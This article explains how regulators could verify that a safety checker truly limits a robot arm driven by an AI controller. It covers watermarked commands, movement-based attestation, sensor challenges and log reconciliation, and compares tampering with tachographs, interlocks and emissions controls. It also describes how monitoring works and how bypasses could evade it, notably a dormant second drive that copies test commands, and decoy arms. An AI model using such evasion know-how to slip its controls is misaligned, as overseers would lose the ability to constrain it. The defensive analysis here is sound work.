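A watchdog that reacts quickly limits how far the elbow can travel after the messages stop, but it also stops the arm when only a few messages are lost. Suppose one message in a hundred goes missing at random. A watchdog that trips after two missing messages in a row would stop the elbow about every 100 seconds. One that trips after five would stop it about once in three years, and the elbow in the earlier example would still stop at 89 degrees. Real interference often destroys several messages in a row, so false stops would be more common than these figures suggest.

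People who suffer too many false stops tend to find ways to defeat the check. The US military may have done so with its missiles. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) is part of a discussion about why the launch code was eight zeros before 1977. One participant thought the generals didn't trust a complex system. Another objected to the word "trust" but agreed that the issue was availability, meaning that the missiles had to work when ordered to. A factory manager could similarly keep a rule file that approves everything, although the regulator would be able to tell from the file's hash.

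A false alarm costs much more if it permanently disables the device. For AI chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists capacitors that destroy circuits with excess voltage, tiny one-way switches throughout the chip, and reactive material that burns critical components. It describes such measures as necessary only when a safeguard has to prevent future misuse. A verifier who only needs to detect tampering can rely on a tamper-evident enclosure. For most robot arms, a stop that an inspector can reverse seems better.

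Stopping a device can itself be dangerous. If the elbow has pinned somebody against a workbench, cutting the power and closing the brake holds the person there. A pump that cools a chemical reactor may have to keep running even without its checker. PROFIsafe allows for devices whose safe state is low speed instead of no power, but this gives up part of the protection. If the elbow may still turn at 5 degrees per second without its checker, an owner who removes the checker can still move the arm past 90 degrees, though slowly. A designer has to decide in advance which movements are safe enough to allow without approval, such as backing away from an obstacle, and build only those into the drive. This is easier for a synthesizer, where an unexpected stop usually spoils a batch at most.

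## Can a verifier test the motor's behaviour instead of the chip?

An owner can bypass any check inside a drive by replacing the drive, but the new one still has to move the forearm, and sensors can measure that movement. A verifier can therefore test whether the elbow follows the checker's commands.

Suppose the elbow is at 40 degrees and the AI controller requests 30 degrees per second, a harmless request that the checker would normally forward. At a moment the regulator chose in secret, the checker instead refuses the request, delays it by 50 milliseconds, or sends 28 degrees per second for half a second. The delay leaves the elbow 1.5 degrees behind its expected position, and the lower speed leaves it 1 degree behind. Neither would disturb most jobs. A sensor on the forearm signs its readings with its own key and sends them to the regulator. If the elbow keeps moving at 30 degrees per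 second, its motion doesn't depend on the checker.

The regulator can schedule the tests by sending the checker an encrypted random seed in advance. Both sides use the seed to calculate which commands are tests, so no message on the network reveals them. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) calls this kind of method active detection, in which the defender sends unpredictable commands and checks whether the sensors react as predicted.

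### Adding a secret signal to every command

In 2010 the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant spin until they tore apart. The worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before each attack and played them back in a loop while the centrifuges sped up (Satchidanandan and Kumar, *Dynamic Watermarking*, 2016).

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against such replays, called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands. A genuine reading contains the machine's response to the current signal, while a recording contains its response to an old one. To detect the difference, the controller predicts each reading and calculates the residual *r*, the difference between the reported and predicted values. It then adds up the squares over the last *m* readings:

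*g* = Σ *r*²/*σ*²

Here *σ*² is the normal variance of the residual. Without an attack, *g* follows a chi-squared distribution with mean *m*. With ten independent readings, a threshold of 29.6 gives a false alarm in about one in a thousand windows.

Satchidanandan and Kumar extended the idea from replays to any falsified measurement. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) gives the version for a single quantity, which could be the elbow's speed *y*:

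*y*[*t*+1] = *a* *y*[*t*] + *b* *u*[*t*] + *w*[*t*]

*u*[*t*] = *u*ᵍ[*t*] + *e*[*t*]

The command *u* is the ordinary command *u*ᵍ plus the watermark *e*, a random number with variance *σₑ*². The constants *a* and *b* describe how the joint responds, and *w* is random disturbance with variance *σ_w*². The sensor reports *z*, which equals *y* if nobody has falsified it. Two averages over many readings should then come out as follows:

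average of (*z*[*t*+1] − *a* *z*[*t*] − *b* *u*[*t*])² ≈ *σ_w*²

average of (*z*[*t*+1] − *a* *z*[*t*] − *b* *u*ᵍ[*t*])² ≈ *σ_w*² + *b*²*σₑ*²

The first calculation subtracts the effect of the watermark, leaving only the disturbance. The second leaves the watermark in.

In a simple example, the elbow reaches each commanded speed within one step, so *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The disturbance and the watermark each have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees per second, and therefore a variance of 0.25.

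| Reported speed | First average | Second average |
|---|---|---|
| True speed of an elbow that follows the checker | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| True speed of an elbow that follows the AI controller directly | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Forged, equal to the controller's request | 0.25 | 0 |
| Forged, equal to the request plus invented noise with variance 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each of the two forged reports passes one test and fails the other, so the method needs both. An average of 200 squared readings is typically within about 10% of its true value, so two seconds of data would be enough to distinguish these four cases.

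Satchidanandan and Kumar assume that the actuators can be trusted but the sensors may be malicious. A regulator would distrust the whole route between the checker and the forearm, but the same mathematics applies. They prove that, under suitable conditions, even if every sensor is malicious, the sensors can't add distortion with an average power above zero without being detected. This result is stronger for long-run performance than for safety, because a single one-second swing past 90 degrees adds almost nothing to a year's average but could injure someone. They also derive tests that work on a finite record, limit the detection delay and control the rate of false alarms.

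### Watermarks on motors and robot arms

A larger watermark is easier to detect but makes the machine's movement rougher. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's size while the machine runs, and its tests included a physical stepper motor. When a replay attack began, the detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples.

Robots that steer by camera are harder to test because nobody has a simple equation for what the next image should look like. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, train a neural network to predict it. An encoder reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and the network predicts how those numbers should change, given the watermarked commands. Their test case is a simulated UR5, a common industrial arm,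 which reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. If an attacker replays old images, the average error stays the same but its spread increases. For a single number, the variance rises from *σ*₀² to about

*σ*₀² + *b*²(*σₑ*² + *σₑ*′²)

where *σₑ*² is the variance of the current watermark, *σₑ*′² that of the watermark in the recording, and *b* the sensitivity of the image to the command. Both watermarks add to the error because the current one is missing from the image and the old one shouldn't be there.

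The detector adds each new error to a running total, then moves the total towards zero by a fixed amount. Ordinary errors mostly disappear, while a persistent increase in error accumulates until the total crosses an alarm threshold. The designer sets the threshold by choosing the average number of updates between false alarms. If the detector updates every ten steps of 10 milliseconds and the designer allows one false alarm per 10,000 updates on average, an untampered arm will raise one about every 17 minutes. Reducing that to one a year would require an average of 315 million updates between false alarms. When the evidence persists, a supervisor brings the arm to a smooth stop using joint measurements that Parameshwaran and colleagues assume are trustworthy.

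They also assume that the attacker can't observe the watermark. An owner can probably read it from the bus between the checker and the drive, unless the bus is encrypted or inside a sealed unit.

The 2025 paper on cars instead uses watermarking to match network addresses to the cars in a camera's view, which may be closer to what a regulator needs. In a factory with twenty identical arms, a regulator could give each checker a different watermark and use a camera to see which arm follows which checker.

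### Attestation through movement

*PAtt* (2019) combines software attestation with a check of the physical process. It is meant for programmable logic controllers (the industrial computers that run much factory equipment), which typically lack hardware support for attestation. The controller measures its own program and data, then encodes the result in the order of its operations. These changes in order don't affect the job but leave a distinctive trace in the sensor readings.

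For example, an arm that picks up four screws can do so in 24 different orders. The regulator's nonce and a hash of the checker's memory could select one of them, and the regulator would calculate which order to expect. A program that had to guess would be right about once in 24 attempts. Guessing all five orders in five rounds would succeed about once in 24⁵, or 8 million, attempts.

The researchers tested PAtt on a real controller connected to a robot arm, against attackers who changed the program or reported false sensor readings. PAtt detected these attacks with 97% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. Even a 3% false-alarm rate would be too high for an arm that repeats the check every few minutes.

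A verifier can learn more from physical traces than from a log of commands. In *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation*, Amorim, Kann and colleagues (2024) use a theorem prover to show that every permitted sequence of commands is safe. If a controller departs from the permitted sequences, for instance by storing an item in a model warehouse that is full, the system triggers a fail-safe. But they trust the hardware and the software that drives it, so a permitted command sequence would pass even if something else were controlling the motor.

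In *TAT*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the most direct successor to PAtt for robot arms. They define *trajectory integrity* as an arm's motion following its intended path. Their system compares recorded events and joint measurements with a graph of timed motion events that describes the path. On an open-source arm, this added at most 0.14% to execution time and 2.30% to memory use. They tested the system by changing parameters that affect motion. The wrong gear ratio that sent the elbow to 110.6 degrees in the earlier example is an error of this kind, and a sensor on the output side of the gearbox would show it.

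### Physical fingerprints

A verifier can also use a device's reaction time to help identify it. In *Who's in Control of Your Control System?* (2016), David Formby and colleagues proposed identifying industrial devices by how long they take to process a request for data, or by how long a physical operation takes, such as switching a relay. They evaluated these methods using five months of network traffic from a working electrical substation and laboratory experiments. These timings identify a type of device, so a second drive of the same model would presumably pass. A 2019 Black Hat talk, *Sensor and Process Fingerprinting in Industrial Control Systems*, presented a related method that uses noise in sensors and industrial processes to detect both cyber and physical attacks.

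The elbow motor's acceleration can help a verifier tell whether the motor is still attached to the forearm. Suppose the forearm has a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² and the gearbox has a ratio of 100 to 1. The forearm then adds 1/100², or 0.0001 kg·m², to the inertia at the motor. If the rotor has the same inertia, the motor accelerates twice as fast for the same current when detached from the forearm. The owner could hide this difference by attaching a flywheel. But the forearm's weight also exerts a torque on the motor that varies with the joint angle, so a convincing substitute would also need a swinging weight.

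### Challenging the sensor

All these tests depend on the sensor that reports the movement. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a method first presented in 2015 for detecting false signals in active sensors, which emit energy and measure what returns. One example in the paper is a magnetic encoder, which measures a wheel's speed by generating a magnetic field and detecting the teeth of a steel ring as they pass.

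At random moments, PyCRA switches off the sensor's field. The ring can't produce a signal by itself, so the reading should fade. An attacker's coil has to switch off too, but its current takes time to die away. Because the sensor's own field also fades gradually, PyCRA predicts the normal decay, subtracts it from the measured signal, and raises an alarm if the mean square of what remains exceeds a threshold. In one example, the subtraction exposed the attack even though the attacker's signal took only 2 milliseconds to fade and the sensor's took 35.

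The test bed used a steel ring from a Mazda RX7, a motor to turn it and a second coil to imitate the attacker. In more than 30 experiments, a sensor that took 10,000 readings per second could reliably detect attackers who needed 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off. At 30,000 readings per second, it could reliably detect attackers who needed only 100 to 200 microseconds. Shoukry and colleagues report that coils powerful enough for the attack take far longer than 200 microseconds to switch off. Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

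They also used PyCRA to detect an antenna eavesdropping on a radio tag. In over an hour of measurements, PyCRA detected every eavesdropper close enough to pick up the exchange. They had set the threshold so that a tag alone didn't trigger an alarm.

An attacker also has to detect when the field comes back, and PyCRA can make this harder by restoring it at reduced strength for a random time. Reducing the amplitude by a factor of *β* increases the attacker's detection delay by a factor of *β*², so half the amplitude gives four times the delay. If the attacker has a probability *α* of switching back on too early on each challenge, *K* challenges expose the attack with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − *α*)^*K*. With *α* = 1%, this is 99.3% after 500 challenges.

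PyCRA could protect the elbow's angle sensor from a coil held beside it. But Shoukry and colleagues assume that the attacker can't reach the sensor's hardware or wiring, and that the object it measures is genuine. An owner with a workshop could move the whole sensor to another joint.

### When a bypass re-enables a forbidden movement

In what control theorists call an *actuator enablement attack*, an attacker enables an action that a supervisor has disabled. In *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems*, Carvalho, Wu and colleagues (2018) work out when a defender can prevent the resulting harm. They model the machine as a set of states connected by events, only some of which the supervisor can disable and only some of which it can observe. A detector watches the observable events, and once it is certain of an attack, the supervisor disables every event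 it can.

In the paper's smallest example, the supervisor disables event *b* when the machine is in state 2. An attacker enables *b* anyway, which takes the machine to state 3. From there, event *c* leads to state 4, which is unsafe. The detector identifies the attack at state 3, but nobody can disable *c*, so detection comes too late to prevent the move to state 4.

For the elbow, *b* could be a forbidden burst of speed and *c* the momentum that carries the joint past its limit. At 60 degrees per second the elbow needs 30 degrees to stop, so the brake has to close before the joint reaches 60 degrees. If a bypass starts driving the joint at that speed from 50 degrees, the detector and the brake together have 167 milliseconds to respond. The watermark test in the earlier example needed two seconds of data, so it could show that somebody had used a bypass but couldn't prevent the movement.

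Carvalho and colleagues call a system *AE-safe controllable* if, after every possible attack, the detector becomes certain while the supervisor can still disable an event that leads to harm. They show that under their defence the machine avoids every unsafe state if and only if it has this property. It fails in three cases:

- The machine can reach an unsafe state while the detector is still uncertain.
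- The detector becomes certain only when the machine is already in an unsafe state.
- The detector becomes certain in time, but events outside the supervisor's control can still lead to an unsafe state.

An engineer only has to test the property against an attacker who overrides every refusal, because a system that is safe against this attacker is also safe against one who attacks less often. Carvalho and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states.

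The third case, in which the attacker can keep enabling actions after detection, matters most for the elbow. If a second drive powers the motor, the checker cannot stop the motor by withdrawing its approval from the first drive. It needs a stop that works whichever drive powers the motor, such as a brake strong enough to hold the joint against the motor.

An attacker who also controls the sensors may never be detected. Zhang, Seatzu and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for the analysis of supervised discrete event systems under attack*, call an attacker *stealthy* if everything the supervisor can observe during the attack could also occur without one:

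observations under attack ⊆ observations without attack

The attacker is *effective* if the machine can still reach an unsafe state. An owner who raises the elbow to 110 degrees while its only angle sensor reports a plausible movement to 88 is both stealthy and effective, because no analysis of that sensor's record can distinguish it from the record of an arm that actually moved to 88.

The timing of an attack also affects its consequences. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a system's tolerance for a given kind of attack over a given period. It notes that an attacker may need minutes to rupture a chemical reactor, hours to burn out a motor and days to destroy centrifuges. A regulator who matches records once an hour could intervene in the slower attacks, but would be too late for an elbow, which can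 go from a safe angle to a dangerous one in under a second.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a bypass is active during a share *f* of the regulator's tests, and each of those tests catches it with probability *q*. The probability that at least one of *n* independent tests catches it is

1 − (1 − *fq*)^*n*

If the owner uses the bypass 1% of the time and each test is 90% reliable, then *f* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.9. One test has a 0.9% chance of catching the bypass, and 500 tests have a 98.9% chance of catching it at least once. At one test every ten minutes, 500 tests take about three and a half days. If the bypass is active only 0.01% of the time, the regulator needs about 51,000 tests for the same confidence, which would take almost a year at that pace.

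False alarms grow with the number of tests too. If an honest arm fails one test in a thousand because of noise, it has a 39% chance of failing at least one in 500. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 arms this way and one in a hundred has a bypass. The tests produce about 5,000 false alarms and 450 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. Requiring more evidence helps:

| Rule for reporting an arm after 500 tests | Honest arms reported | Arms with a bypass reported |
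|---|---|---|
| At least one failed test | 39% | 99% |
| At least two failed tests | 9% | 96% |
| At least three failed tests | 1.4% | 88% |
| A failed test and a failed repeat immediately afterwards | 0.05% | 98% |

An immediate repeat works best here because the table assumes that noise is independent between tests and that a bypass stays active long enough for the repeat. But a worn gearbox or a heavier gripper could make an arm with no bypass fail repeatedly, so the regulator would need to update its model of the arm after repairs. An owner could also switch the bypass off as soon as the arm failed a test.

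### A bypass that waits

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats *f* as a fixed share of the time, as if the owner used the bypass at random. If the owner never uses the bypass during a test, *f* is zero, and so is the probability of detection for any number of tests.

The owner doesn't need to know the regulator's secret schedule to do this. Suppose the owner connects a second drive to the elbow's motor and programs it to copy every command the checker sends, including watermarks, delays and refusals. The second drive departs from the checker only when the AI controller requests a movement past 90 degrees that the owner wants. The regulator's harmless tests all take place below 90 degrees, so the elbow passes every one.

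The copying might add a small delay, which a fast sensor could detect the way PyCRA detects a slow coil. But a modern drive can respond within a millisecond, and a sensor that reports every 10 milliseconds would miss so short a delay. An owner could also leave the original drive in control and connect the second one only when needed.

The regulator could instead test forbidden commands by asking the AI controller to request 95 degrees and checking whether the elbow moves there. If the bypass were active, the test would cause the dangerous movement, which might be acceptable in an empty cell but not next to a worker. A safer test would lower the checker's limit to 70 degrees for a few minutes and request 75. A crude bypass that overrides every refusal would then move the elbow to 75 degrees, which would reveal the bypass without causing harm. However, an owner who knows that the real limit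 is 90 can recognise a refusal at 75 as a test and not override it.

Harmless tests therefore show that the checker can stop the motor, but not that nothing else can move it. They are most useful against bypasses that operate all the time, such as a wrongly connected drive, and against owners who save money or time only by using a bypass often.

### Matching approvals with movement

To catch a dormant bypass, a verifier needs a record of the moment when somebody uses it. The checker's log can't supply this alone, because it contains only the commands that reached the checker. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a book about AI agents in company software, describes the same problem with software that enforces policies. A report of no violations looks the same whether nobody broke the rules or the violations bypassed the software. The book proposes *trace reconciliation*,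 which compares the sealed log of decisions with a separate log of actions, collected where they take effect.

In the arm, the checker would sign a record of each approved speed and its time. An independent sensor would sign a record of the forearm's angle, and a meter would record the arm's power draw. If the checker approved a movement that should have ended at 87.8 degrees and the forearm reached 97, the records would not match. Tachographs in lorries cross-check motion in a similar way.

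Measuring power adds information that the angle alone can't give. A 5 kg forearm with its centre of mass 30 cm from the elbow needs about 14.7 newton-metres of torque to hold it level. Raising it at 30 degrees per second takes about 7.7 watts, plus losses in the motor and gearbox.

| Approved movement | Forearm moves | Arm's supply provides the power | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal operation |
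| No | Yes | Yes | A second source of commands to the drive |
| No | Yes | No | A second drive with its own supply, a person pushing the arm, or gravity |
| Yes | Yes | No | A second drive that copies the checker |
| Yes | No | Yes | A jammed joint or a motor detached from the forearm |

The fourth row is the most valuable because it can expose a copying bypass before anyone uses it to break the rule. It can do so only if the second drive has a separate power supply. An owner can avoid detection this way by connecting the second drive to the metered supply, although the idle original drive might then leave other traces, such as an unusual current pattern.

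A verifier that compares only speeds can miss small errors that add up. Suppose it accepts a difference of 0.5 degrees per second, which is reasonable given the sensor's noise. In one minute, a bypass that stays just within this tolerance can move the elbow 30 degrees further than the checker approved. To catch this, the verifier should also compare the measured angle with the angle that the approved speeds imply. The two logs need a common clock, and a gap in either one has to count as missing evidence. Otherwise, the owner could unplug the sensor for a minute and use the bypass then.

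Matching can happen on a distant server after the movement, or in the machine while it moves. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) uses a simulated excavator to compare a single check before a movement with supervision throughout it. The dumping site closed 2.8 seconds after the excavator received its command. A gate that checked only when it sent the command let the machine deposit 1.23 cubic metres in the closed site. A supervisor that kept checking detected the closure at its next step and stopped the machine, although the simulation paused while the supervisor calculated a safe way to stop. For the elbow, a local monitor connected to the brake could prevent some harm, and the regulator's server could make the event harder to hide afterwards.

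*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask whether a system produces independent evidence about why it allowed or rejected each action. If the log included the angle the checker used, the regulator could also spot a slipped sensor like the one in the earlier example.

### Trusting the sensors

If the regulator judges the elbow by its movement, a false sensor reading is as useful to an owner as a false attestation report. The sensors therefore need the same protections as the checker: keys, fresh nonces, tamper detection and someone who confirms where they are. They also have to be separate from the parts they monitor. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021) points out that a software attack on a controller can also compromise an attack detector running on that controller.

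Redundant sensors make deception harder if they measure different things. The laws of motion connect the elbow's angle, speed, acceleration, motor current and power, so a verifier can calculate some of these from the others. Engineers who study faults call this *analytical redundancy*, and it usually takes only simple arithmetic. An owner who falsifies one sensor's readings has to falsify the rest to avoid a contradiction.

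The placement of the sensors matters as much as their number. Three encoders on the motor shaft will give matching readings even if the motor no longer drives the forearm. Accelerometers on the forearm and upper arm can measure the elbow's angle from the direction of gravity, unless the joint's axis is vertical. If an owner altered the shaft sensor to read 88 degrees when the elbow was at 110, the accelerometers would show the 22-degree difference. They would also keep working if somebody replaced the drive, the motor and every cable.

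Multiplying the sensors' individual failure rates would understate the risk of deception, because an owner who can tamper with one sensor can probably tamper with all of them. If three sensors each miss an unauthorised movement 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three miss it only once in a thousand times, but that figure doesn't apply if the owner has tampered with all three. Sensors that the owner doesn't control are more valuable, such as a meter belonging to the electricity company or a camera that an inspector has sealed in place.

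The most thorough deception would use a second complete arm. The owner could move the checker, the drive and all the sensors to it, have it perform approved movements, and run the original arm without any of them. The decoy's records would all be consistent because its equipment and movements would be real. This would cost far more than a cable to the drive, since the decoy has to run whenever the original is expected to work. The decoy would also use power and wear out without making anything, so a regulator could look for one by comparing the recorded movements with the parts the factory ships.

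## What happened when regulators required similar devices in other machines?

Few owners would go as far as building a decoy arm, but it is hard to say how far they would go, because attested robot arms have no track record. The best available evidence comes from other machines. For decades, regulators have required devices in trucks, cars, factories and nuclear plants that record or prevent things the people running them might want to do.

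The figures on tampering vary in quality. Some are counts of manipulated devices that police found in trucks they stopped, which leave out any the police missed. Many of the larger figures are estimates based on sales records or expert opinion.

### Tachographs in trucks

A tachograph records when a truck or bus driver drives and rests, so that officials can enforce the European Union's limits on driving time. It has a recorder in the cab, called the vehicle unit, connected by cable to a motion sensor on the gearbox. Unlike the elbow's checker, it doesn't block anything. Around six million vehicles had one at the end of 2010, according to a 2011 impact assessment by the European Commission. According to the same assessment, an owner might cheat because staff costs make up 30–40% of a haulage firm's operating costs, so a firm that ignores the rest rules can undercut its competitors.

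The sensor encrypts its signal, and a technician has to pair the sensor with the vehicle unit. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), pairing is part of calibration, which requires a card that authorities issue only to approved workshops, fitters and manufacturers. The vehicle unit records its last 20 pairings. It also logs an event when the sensor's data stop arriving or fail authentication, or when the power is off for more than a fifth of a second. The workshop also seals the sensor to the gearbox. In the logical model of the cuckoo attack, the workshop would be the trusted person who vouches that this recorder belongs to this gearbox.

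The encryption protects the signal only after the sensor has produced it, and a magnet can interfere with how the sensor detects movement in the gearbox. The genuine sensor then sends the vehicle unit an authentic message that the truck is standing still. The elbow's slipped angle sensor caused the same problem. In 2011 the Commission reported that magnets and more "exotic devices" were on sale for this purpose. Two European associations of police and inspectors thought such frauds made up around 30% of tachograph offences, but nobody had counted them.

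*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* had already introduced a countermeasure, which applied to new equipment from October 2012. The vehicle unit had to compare the sensor's signal with an independent source of motion data. If the sensor reported zero speed for more than a minute while the other source showed movement, the unit had to record a "vehicle motion conflict". New sensors also had to be immune to magnetic fields or react to them in a way the unit would log as a fault. The unit stores motion conflicts in its own memory and not on the driver's card, so an officer who reads only the card won't see them.

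In smart tachographs, which have been mandatory in new vehicles since June 2019, the second source is a satellite receiver. Trucks can lose the satellite signal without any tampering, so the European Commission (2016) specified that a missing position can't trigger a motion conflict. The second version, mandatory in new vehicles since August 2023, also contains an internal motion sensor. Logistics UK, a trade association, says this sensor works independently of the satellites and the gearbox sensor. If it detects movement and the gearbox sensor doesn't, the unit records a conflict.

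### Querying a truck as it passes

Smart tachographs also have a short-range radio link, which is probably the closest thing to remote attestation in everyday law enforcement. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023) describes how it works. A roadside officer points a reader at a moving truck, and the tachograph returns up to 25 pieces of information, many of them "true" or "false". They cover events from the last ten days, including motion conflicts, power interruptions, sensor faults and attempted security breaches. The officer needs an official card to decrypt them.

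The guidance calls the link a preselection tool because it helps an officer decide which trucks to stop. Officers don't fine drivers based on the radio message alone, but have to stop the truck and then confirm the information in an ordinary inspection.

One of the 25 items is the truck's current speed, which is unusually useful because the officer can compare it with how the truck is moving. If the tachograph reports 0 km/h while the truck passes at 80 km/h, something is wrong, even if the cryptography is sound. A regulator who queries the elbow's checker from another city can't make this comparison because they can't see the arm.

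Other evidence comes from reading the records afterwards. The Commission's 2011 assessment mentions impossible accelerations, broken seals and logged events as signs of manipulation. It adds that officers at the roadside can rarely see the manipulating device because it is usually hard to reach, but a workshop can find it. Seals were a weak point because there was no European minimum standard for them and fake ones were easy to buy online. Some operators put seals on parts that didn't need any, to avoid fines from officers who didn't know the rules.

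The 2011 assessment gives figures for 2007–2008, ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021) gives results from two operations by a network of European traffic police, and the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) gives figures for 2021–2022.

| Period | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | About 3% of nine million roadside checks | Any misuse or manipulation of the recording equipment |
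| Before 2011 | 10–20% of British roadside checks | Fraud or manipulation, reported informally |
| October 2020 | 321 cases in 206,304 trucks (0.16%) | Manipulation found during one operation |
| February 2021 | 796 cases in 329,429 trucks and buses (0.24%) | Manipulation found during one operation |
| 2021–2022 | 12% of all offences found | Recording-equipment offences, with no separate figure for manipulation |

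The highest rate in the table is about a hundred times the lowest, mostly because the rates measure different things. For example, driving with somebody else's card is misuse but doesn't involve tampering with the equipment. Officers also tend to stop trucks that look suspicious, which raises the rate, and they miss hidden devices, which lowers it. In 2011 the Commission based its calculations on a working assumption that 2% of the fleet was breaking the tachograph rules.

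Detected manipulation rose between the two ROADPOL operations, and an earlier Commission report, summarised by the European Parliament, also noted a rise at the roadside. This could reflect more cheating or better detection, but the means of detection did not clearly improve. Between 2019–2020 and 2021–2022, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and sets of analysis equipment fell from 13,031 to 8,336. Checks at company premises found 3.81 offences of all kinds per 100 working days examined, compared with 2.11 at the roadside.

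One manipulated device can hide many offences. On 3 November 2026, Austrian police stopped a truck driver on the Tauern motorway whom they suspected of manipulating driving and rest records, and found 34 offences, according to Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026).

### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester that keeps a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. US courts and licensing agencies order people convicted of drunk driving to install them. According to NHTSA (2013), the US road safety agency, drivers must also give further samples while the engine is running, so that they can't pass one test and then start drinking. Switching off the engine in traffic would be dangerous, so a failed retest typically sets off an alarm and is logged.

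AAMVA's *Ignition Interlock Model Legislation*, a template that an association of North American licensing authorities wrote for lawmakers, defines an interlock partly by its wiring, as a device that connects the ignition system to a breath analyser. A breath analyser that wasn't connected to the ignition wouldn't qualify, however well it worked. A law on safety checkers could likewise define a checker by its connection to the actuators, so that a disconnected one would no longer legally count.

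Interlocks typically also log when an engine is running without a passed test. The device monitors the car's electrical system and checks whether it approved the engine running, so it can record a start that bypassed it but can't prevent one. This is a small version of matching approvals with movement, and it works only while the interlock is connected to the car's electrics. Disconnecting it completely leaves a gap in the log as evidence.

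A log is useful only if somebody acts on it. NHTSA studied nine states with many interlocks, including Texas, Florida and Washington, to learn how officials used the logs to monitor offenders. Its specifications for the devices include a laboratory test for tampering and circumvention. The test uses artificial breath samples, one of them cooled, according to a later correction by NHTSA. Passing shows that a device resists the methods tested.

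The easiest ways around an interlock are to have a sober friend blow into it or to borrow another car, and neither requires tampering. The interlock doesn't record trips in another car, so even a perfect count of logged violations would understate how often offenders avoid the test. Fortune reports that Mari Leavitt, a Washington state legislator, cited studies in which around three-quarters of people who lost their licences drove anyway. Those people had no right to drive at all, but the figure suggests that an interlock on one car might be a weak restriction on someone who can get another.

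### Speed limiters for repeat offenders

Intelligent speed assistance, which US states have recently begun to require, resembles the elbow's checker more closely. It stops a car from exceeding the local speed limit. In a demonstration described in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* (2026), a driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. An alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. In effect, the driver is the untrusted controller, the pedal position is the request, and the limiter controls how much of that request reaches the engine.

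Since 1 July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order speed limiters for drivers convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding. Boleman (2026), in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, reports that the device uses GPS to apply posted limits. GHSA (2026), which represents state highway safety offices, lists similar laws in the District of Columbia, Washington state and Maryland, and bills in at least five other states.

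Like the elbow's checker with a slipped sensor, a limiter that relies on GPS will enforce the wrong limit if it has the wrong position or an outdated map. The driver could also restore the direct connection between the pedal and the engine, or use another car.

Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2029, lets drivers override the speed limiter three times a month, according to Land Line, a magazine for truckers. The overrides may make the whole scheme stronger, because a driver who can legally exceed the limit in an emergency has less reason to look for a permanent bypass.

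Virginia's programme is only five months old, too young for useful figures on tampering. Police speed measurements will eventually be a good source, because they can reveal a limiter that isn't working without anyone opening the car. If a camera records a car with a limiter travelling at 90 mph, the limiter has failed or somebody has bypassed it.

### Emission controls on diesel trucks

Modern diesel trucks have filters and catalysts that remove soot and nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The engine computer monitors this equipment through sensors, and on many trucks it reduces the engine's power when the equipment stops working. Owners who remove the equipment typically get more power, lower fuel consumption or fewer repairs, while other people breathe the dirtier exhaust.

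Some owners remove the hardware and load engine software that works without it. Others add electronics that send the engine computer the signals a working system would send. These devices are the truck's version of a dummy load, because the computer accurately records signals that no longer reflect the exhaust. An inspector would find no fault codes in the computer but would quickly find the problem by measuring the exhaust.

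The US Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces the rules, estimated that people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about ten years, roughly 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with such controls (EPA, 2020). Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides. EPA compared this to adding 9 million legal trucks to the roads, or about 16 for each altered truck.

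According to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*, investigators estimated the number of trucks from device sales records, inspections and interviews rather than from the trucks' own computers. They took care not to count a sale twice, and an EPA official called the estimate "the floor". The pollution figures are less direct, because EPA extrapolated them from tests and modelling of three trucks.

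The 15% covers only the tampering that EPA's own investigations had found, and EPA (2020) says it is not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. In a podcast (EPA, 2023), a member of EPA's enforcement staff estimated that up to 40% of all diesel trucks had been tampered with, which allows for other types of truck, partial tampering and sellers that investigators hadn't identified.

Going after sellers was efficient, since one company's records could reveal thousands of altered trucks. This would be harder with robot arms, because a second motor drive is an ordinary spare part, while an emissions defeat device has so few legitimate uses that selling one is suspicious.

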